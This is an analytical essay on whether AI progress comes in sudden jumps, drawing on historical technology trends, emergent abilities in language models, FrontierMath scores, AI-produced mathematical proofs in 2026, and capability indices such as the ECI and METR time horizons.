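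On those rounded figures, a straight-line trend gains 0.0015 a year, so the jump equals about three million years of progress. An exponential trend doubles every 500 years and would need about eleven more doublings, or 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and finds a jump of about 7,000 years on an exponential trend and more than 3,000 on every other trend it tests. The exact number matters little, but every reasonable curve through the earlier explosives falls far short of the bomb's power.

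The main cause seems to be that splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction. Christiano, who usually expects a slightly worse version of any technology to come first, accepts in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the arguments for a jump are much stronger here than for any other technology. There is no energy source between chemical and nuclear that a weaker weapon could use, and making a nuclear bomb less powerful or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper.

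Heavy spending is another possible cause of the jump. Physicists mostly did not think a bomb was feasible until about 1939, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars building one. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the spending may instead have been a result of the jump, because nobody has a reason to spend a little each year on a weapon that will work only after a huge outlay.

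However, the first nuclear weapons were not obviously a cheaper way to blow things up. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development included, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. These estimates are rough, and they favour TNT because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Christiano estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing per person killed.

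Some readers of his essay thought cost was the wrong measure, because a single aircraft could destroy a city, which had previously taken a whole bombing campaign. Others replied that the bombers of the time were easy to shoot down and that the United States had very few usable bombs as late as 1948. On either view, the jump in explosive power doesn't show how suddenly the military balance changed.

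Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually have in mind the chain reaction in a single pile of uranium, like Fermi's in Chicago, which has nothing to do with how fast explosives improved.

### Penicillin

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump of even ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, despite penicillin's reputation for suddenly defeating the disease. The largest step, equal to five years of progress, came in about 1940, but even in June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of the early fall, though the researchers found the timing strange and acknowledged that they might have misunderstood something.

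The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, which was a great improvement. But progress was already fast when penicillin arrived, because the arsenic drug that replaced mercury in 1910, known as the "magic bullet", had also been a great improvement.

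The study's two AI trends were smooth as well. Chess programs never jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and their most noticeable jump, in 2008, was about four years' worth. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made deep neural networks the leading method for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on only two years of contest results.

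### How selection distorts the count

AI Impacts treats its 32% figure as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. It collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some by offering a bounty and others by searching the web for images of abrupt graphs. It then chose metrics partly because they looked likely to contain a jump. The group says its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

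Other errors have the opposite effect and make jumps look rarer. AI Impacts dropped many suggestions for lack of data, so its count would miss a sudden improvement in something that people never measured. It also excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing, since any rise from zero counts as an infinite number of years of progress. It is also strict about which jumps count as robust. The price of books in England fell sharply after the printing press arrived, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the fall to qualify.

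Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in jumps, and read about each one. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

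This is probably closer to the true rate, but the work behind it is much rougher. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia entries, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. A commenter from AI Impacts added that the answer depends on how broadly one defines a technology. A broad category like robotics has many more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one like condoms, and AI may be more like robotics.

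Another commenter doubted that the exercise helped much in thinking about AI risk, because almost anything looks continuous in hindsight, given enough archival research. He asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed away any jumps, and had counted radar as one even though it went through several versions during the Second World War. The commenter still has a point about the AI Impacts method, because a smooth graph shows only that some specialist could have followed the trend.

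### What the record implies for AI

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends it studied. An estimate of the chance that AI will jump in the next ten years might start near 1%. The 14% figure is a better starting point for estimating the chance that AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump. Selection of trends probably makes both figures too high, though the average also includes long periods when technology barely moved, which lowers the 1%.

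Both figures are higher than AI Impacts once expected. It called jumps extremely rare when it had verified only about five, and Grace wrote in 2020 that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Sempere raised his figure for AI to 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump, but he said he hadn't reached that number in a principled way.

Google DeepMind relies on this record in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The plan assumes that general capability will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, which would let the company test its safeguards as systems improve. Google DeepMind reasons that thousands of researchers are working on many separate parts of the problem, so after a breakthrough in one part, the others will usually still limit overall progress. The company accepts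 that a completely new approach to AI could make the historical record irrelevant.

The record of past technologies also doesn't show how fast AI will improve in calendar time. Unlike bridges and explosives, AI could do the research that improves it, and its capability could then rise sharply within months while staying on trend for the amount of research done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. According to the paper, the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are of similar size, overall research effort would grow at roughly AI's pace.

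AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate anything, so we need a particular reason to expect that of this one. That seems fair, and the evidence so far neither provides such a reason nor rules one out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites estimates of the returns to software research, where a value above 1 would let progress feed on itself. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83. Estimates for other fields tended to be above 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

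The 1% and 14% figures count only single steps, but a century of progress in a decade would be a change of pace. In AI Impacts' data, Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 with at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, slightly more than the 12 with a large, robust jump. In 14 of the 15, a change of pace coincided with a jump of at least ten years. The superconductor record, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace calls this link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

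## Steady gains that looked sudden in language models and mathematics

A language model's abilities have no natural unit, such as kelvin or tons, so researchers have to choose a test and a way to score it. The scoring method can make steady improvement look sudden. Debate about this began in 2022 over tasks as simple as adding three-digit numbers. The question matters again now that AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics within a few months of one another.

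### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones don't. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better above it. They measured size by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

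One gain that looked sudden was on a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. On another test, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers thought its design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had suggested.

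These jumps appear between models of different sizes, rather than over time. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training compute, so the comparison can't show whether the ability would have appeared gradually in models between the two.

### How marking can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, measures such as exact match give a model credit only for a completely correct answer. Meanwhile, the probability the model assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word) can rise smoothly.

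If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets an entire answer of *n* tokens right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per token | Success on a 10-token answer | Success on a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.8 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 percentage points to success on the ten-token answer, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 55. Success on the longer answer barely rises until accuracy per token passes about 0.95. GPT-3's results fit this pattern, because four- and five-digit sums needed a model with 175 billion parameters, while three-digit sums needed one with 13 billion.

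Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six of their tasks, the probability of the correct answer was rising in models whose scores were still flat. But they didn't think this fully explained emergence, because scores also rose abruptly on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick the right option.

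This reply is weaker than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, a model gives whichever answer has the higher probability. Its score doesn't change if the probability of the right answer goes from 30% to 49%, but it goes from wrong to right if the probability then reaches 51%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule. If *Z* is a model's underlying score at scale *s* and τ is the level needed to pass, a pass-or-fail test reports

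*A*(*s*) = probability that *Z*(*s*) > τ.

Even when *Z* changes smoothly with scale, *A* can change sharply.

A better reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't make a payment to an account number with one wrong digit. If success on a useful task goes from 11% to 90%, the change is real for anyone who depends on that task, even if accuracy per token rose smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent. The smooth measure is more useful for forecasting because it improves before the task becomes possible, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use it to predict the model size at which the jump would occur.

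### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Some transitions remain sharp however the answers are scored. Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear when the loss falls to a "tipping point", and that this point doesn't disappear under continuous metrics.

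The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps. It also cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in a model's internal workings during a single training run. The evidence from single runs is especially useful because it compares a model with itself slightly earlier in training, so wide gaps between model sizes can't explain the transitions.

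Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends intervening on the model, for instance by disabling the part of the network that seems responsible for an ability and checking whether the ability disappears. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the possibility that larger models are simply better at using the examples in a prompt. That skill improves predictably and might make many separate abilities seem to appear at once.

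The dispute is only indirectly relevant to how general models are, because the number of things a model can do can rise smoothly even if each ability appears suddenly, as long as different abilities appear at different times. Wei and colleagues did find a sharp rise on a broad test of 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. But that test is multiple choice, so the marking may partly explain that rise too.

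### From about 5% to 98% on FrontierMath

The same problem affects one of the fastest rises in scores on any AI test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. It began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private, and a model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score at launch as about 5%.

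The next four records in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Claude Fable 5's score, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the last score.

| Date | System | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
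| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026, corrected test | GPT-6 Astra | 98% (97.6% before rounding) | 40 of 41 |

The rise from 38% to 88% is the only step that looks abrupt, and much of it comes from a change in the test. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

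Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's collection of scores from several sources, shows how much revising the benchmark changed scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. Removing seven problems could explain only about six points of that gain. Most of the rest probably came from the corrected problems, on which the old answer key would have marked a right answer wrong.

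If the corrections had doubled every earlier score, as they did for GPT-5.5, the record scores would be roughly 10%, 26%, 38%, 62%, 76%, 88% and 98%. This adjustment is crude and probably overstates the stronger systems' scores, since a Google system rose only from 48% to about 76%. Still, with it, the sudden jump becomes a steep but fairly even rise over 14 months.

Problems that systems solved only some of the time are another sign of gradual progress. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, different systems had solved a combined total of 13 Tier 4 problems at least once, though the best single run had solved nine. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, which raised the combined total to 17, and the next record was 18. Each new model mostly became reliable at problems that earlier ones had solved occasionally, so the combined total gave some indication of the next score.

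A single company's progress can look much more abrupt than the field's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, only months before Fable 5 scored 88%. Rival models had already made much of that gain.

The early scores have other weaknesses. From November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens to work with, which may have helped later systems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but memorised answers are unlikely to explain its results, because GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen and only 18% of the others.

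### The proofs of 2026

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, but during 2026 AI systems also began to settle open questions. OpenAI announced in May that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof relied on a completely new construction.

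Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) tries to measure how unusual this was. It ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mentioned them in the titles and abstracts of papers. In the six months to December, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100. The previous record for a whole year was four. They resolved 95 of the top 300, which equals more than 25 years of progress at the earlier rate of about 1% a year. Treated as a single step, this would easily pass the ten-year mark that AI Impacts used for past technologies, and if the new rate continues, it will also be a lasting increase in the rate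 of progress.

### Where the Navier–Stokes result stands

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was announced on 8 September and is narrower than many headlines suggested. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, and it states the problem in four versions.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI settled the two versions of the problem that amount to a disproof. OpenAI's system proved that the flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that the proof doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

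OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would take its time evaluating the work and assigning credit. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

Credit is disputed because two other researchers were close to the same result. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They proved a similar breakdown for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

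### A jump in ability or a trend crossing a threshold

The best evidence for a jump is OpenAI's own description of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a "step change in performance" helped persuade it to try the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI tried all six remaining problems, using up to 10,000 AI agents at a time for 88 hours. One of its researchers said the company hadn't expected to solve any. Outsiders can't compare this model with earlier ones because OpenAI hasn't released it.

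But weaker results had come first. Buckmaster and Alpöge got most of the way to OpenAI's result using less capable models and much of their own expertise. In August, three months before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an internal Claude model proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%. This shows that AI was already making large advances on the problem, although the percentage doesn't measure how close anyone was to a full proof, since even 100% in the limit would leave room for exceptions.

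Tests that use comparable problems over time also suggest fairly steady improvement. First Proof gives AI systems ten new research problems in each round, all with unpublished solutions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven right in June. By October, the best got nine right (First Proof, 2026). OpenAI's model and the leading academic system each solved two more than in June. With so few problems, a gain of two could be partly luck, but there is no sign of a sudden leap.

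*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is the clearest example of a threshold. Five models each had one attempt, with a budget of $300, at each of 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 98% on Tier 4, resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The same model scored near the top of the scale on one test and near the bottom on the other, so neither score is much evidence of how quickly its underlying ability had grown.

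The difference between two and none is also too small to prove a jump. A model that could solve 3% of such problems would still fail all 68 about one time in eight. Repeated attempts are more informative. Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. The four other models each tried both conjectures once and failed. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, all eight would have failed only one time in 256, so the success rate on these two problems probably rose sharply with the new model. With extra attempts and bigger budgets, Astra also resolved three more conjectures, but each in only a half or a third of its attempts. A test that allows one attempt can record such problems as unsolved even though the model sometimes solves them.

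### Why the count of solved problems rose so fast

The number of solved problems depends on how many people try as well as on how good the models are. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. A model with a 1% success rate would still have produced about 40 results. Publishing all 372 on one day also made the advance look more abrupt than the work behind it.

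Low costs made it practical to try thousands of problems. Binder estimates that solving a typical problem took about $110 in computing, while a human would need at least about four months of full-time research. His estimate for Navier–Stokes is $2.7 million. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a company can solve a harder problem early by spending far more on it. Once a model can solve ordinary research problems cheaply, a company can work through a backlog mathematicians have built up over decades.

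Mathematicians were also using AI much more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. The increase probably reflects better models, but also habit and publicity.

On this evidence, models' mathematical ability probably rose steeply but steadily until it reached the level of research problems, rather than jumping suddenly. OpenAI's unreleased model may be an exception. Improvement may also have sped up in 2026, but the count of solved problems can't show whether it did, because the number of attempts rose too.

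Researchers could help separate these possibilities by giving older models the same 4,000 problems, with the same budgets and many attempts at each. Models that finished training before the proofs came out couldn't have copied them. Success rates of, say, 1%, 3%, 5% and 9% over successive releases would point to a trend, while rates stuck near zero until the last model would point to a jump. Researchers could also test whether older models can solve the same problems for ten or a hundred times the cost. If they can, the new models made existing ability cheaper, but if they fail however much is spent, the case for a jump would be much stronger.

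The order in which problems are solved could also help show whether progress is gradual, because steadily improving AI should solve the easier ones first. Binder found no such order, and AI had resolved five of the ten most-studied problems. But his ranking measures how much attention problems received, not difficulty, and human mathematicians hadn't solved the lower-ranked ones much faster either. In a fairer test, experts would rate the difficulty of problems before anyone solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom's list already provides a fixed set of problems to watch. Astra left 63 of the 68 conjectures unresolved, and later models could resolve them a few at a time or nearly all at once.

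## Reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview as tests for a change of pace

A sharp rise in mathematics could come from companies concentrating on that field. To test whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, researchers need a measure that covers many tasks and stays usable for years. They mostly use two, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. Both show a change of pace in 2024, around the time companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above the company's earlier trend that the pace seemed to be changing again.

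### How the ECI and the time horizon work

A single benchmark is rarely useful for more than a year or two. At first nearly every model fails it, and before long nearly every new model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73% and a model one unit less capable scores 27%.

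A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The ECI's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Whether progress looks straight or curved depends partly on the logistic formula. On a given benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor, so a straight line on the ECI means this ratio grows exponentially.

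A single overall score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon will still fail some ten-minute tasks.

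GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, reached 22 minutes in September 2024. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours that November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, so few tasks can test a 12-hour horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

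The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that as their capability score rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, about every four months at the pace of recent years.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI first found the change by fitting two joined lines to the record ECI scores. In the best fit, the record's growth increased from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.3 to 3.1. Growth in time horizons sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

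Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a line with a possible bend, and a third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The other five curved upwards to different degrees, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date.

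A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the following six months. Then they added the next observation and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

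Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves forecast individual measures about as well, so the results don't establish an exact growth rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

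Epoch AI later updated the ECI analysis with data up to 1 September 2026. The record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the two trend lines were about 4.7 points apart. By the measure AI Impacts used for past technologies, that jump equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of ten years. The change of pace mattered much more, because within a year it had added about 8 points to the old trend.

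The two lines may also explain why Epoch AI's first analysis dated the bend to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale. That analysis required its own two lines to meet, so it couldn't show a jump. The line for reasoning models, if extended backwards, crosses the other line in about February 2024, so a method that has to join the lines will tend to date the change too early.

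The cause of the speed-up is less clear. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and gave models more computing power for each question. Epoch AI uses the label "reasoning models" for all of these changes.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. The evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is strong for tasks with checkable answers but weak for other tasks. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. WeirdML also involves programming, but a single straight line forecast it best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't trained for those conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning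 models, so a change could easily go undetected.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the accompanying document, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores on this version aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

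Anthropic tested for a change of pace by choosing an earlier model as the point where the trend bends, then dividing the slope after that point by the slope before it. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

The range is this wide because the same surprise is spread over different lengths of time. If a new model lands some distance above the old line, then roughly

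slope ratio = 1 + distance above the line ÷ (old slope × years since the bend).

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year. The table uses those two figures with different starting dates for the faster trend.

| Assumed start of the faster trend | Years before Mythos Preview | Approximate slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
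| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| April 2025 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because it fitted lines through several models at once, but they vary for the same reason. The ratio of 4.28 comes from assuming that the whole gain took two months, so it isn't better evidence of acceleration than a ratio of 1.86.

Treated as a single step, 5.8 points is about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Even that figure is uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few could measure its score precisely. Anthropic also says a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look more or less exceptional.

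One new data point isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from a change of pace, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue with later models.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the advances it could identify behind the gain came from human research, with no significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to make public. A research advance of this kind could happen once and not again for years.

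Size is another possible explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train the model. That would have been roughly in line with the industry's trend, but it may have been a large step for Anthropic, and a company can't take such a step every two months.

Anthropic was also catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. Closing that 3.6-point gap could by itself put Anthropic well above its own trend. If a point on Anthropic's scale is about the size of a point on Epoch AI's, catching up could account for more than half of the 5.8 points.

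Epoch AI's table doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does show what the rest of the field was doing.

| Release | Model | ECI | Trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

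These scores stay close to the line partly because Epoch AI used them to draw it. A rough check that avoids this problem is to compare how fast the record rose in two periods. It rose by 14.8 points a year between September 2024 and December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until June 2026. These rates show no sign that the field as a whole sped up in the spring of 2026.

Anthropic's next releases were less informative. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was only one point above the company's old trend. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show where the frontier was heading. Anthropic (2026) said in May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview either.

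The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity, the field that worries people most. A model can be months ahead overall and much further ahead in one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On one test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6.

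### How soon a change of pace would show

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They invented models whose pace of progress suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores for them, and checked when the slope after the estimated bend passed a set multiple of the slope before it. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the doubling after two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect.

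If the pace of AI progress doubled, a three-month delay would allow as much progress as six months at the old pace. The method also raises false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions.

Suppose that one period in five contains a doubling, and that the method detects all of them. Out of a hundred periods, it would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag about 30, so only about two in five flags would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt to investigate further. When they ran it on real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in the spring of 2024, just below their threshold of a doubling.

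When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the supposed break was two months old, and the evidence for it came from one model. Even a real doubling would probably not have been clear yet.

### The case that progress is levelling off

Other researchers expect a slowdown based on the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, but growth then slows and stops. They estimated that the turning point was 6 June 2025, after which each month should bring a smaller gain than the last.

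Later data count heavily against this curve. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. The best horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and 2.3 hours in August, so the curve should level off at about twice those values, between three and four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR had changed its tasks by then, and the estimate is imprecise, but those problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

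Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's ability is the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability, each following its own logistic curve. One can rise quickly while the other levels off, so their product looks exponential as long as new methods keep appearing. Ge and colleagues put the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their model's forecast is much the same as METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

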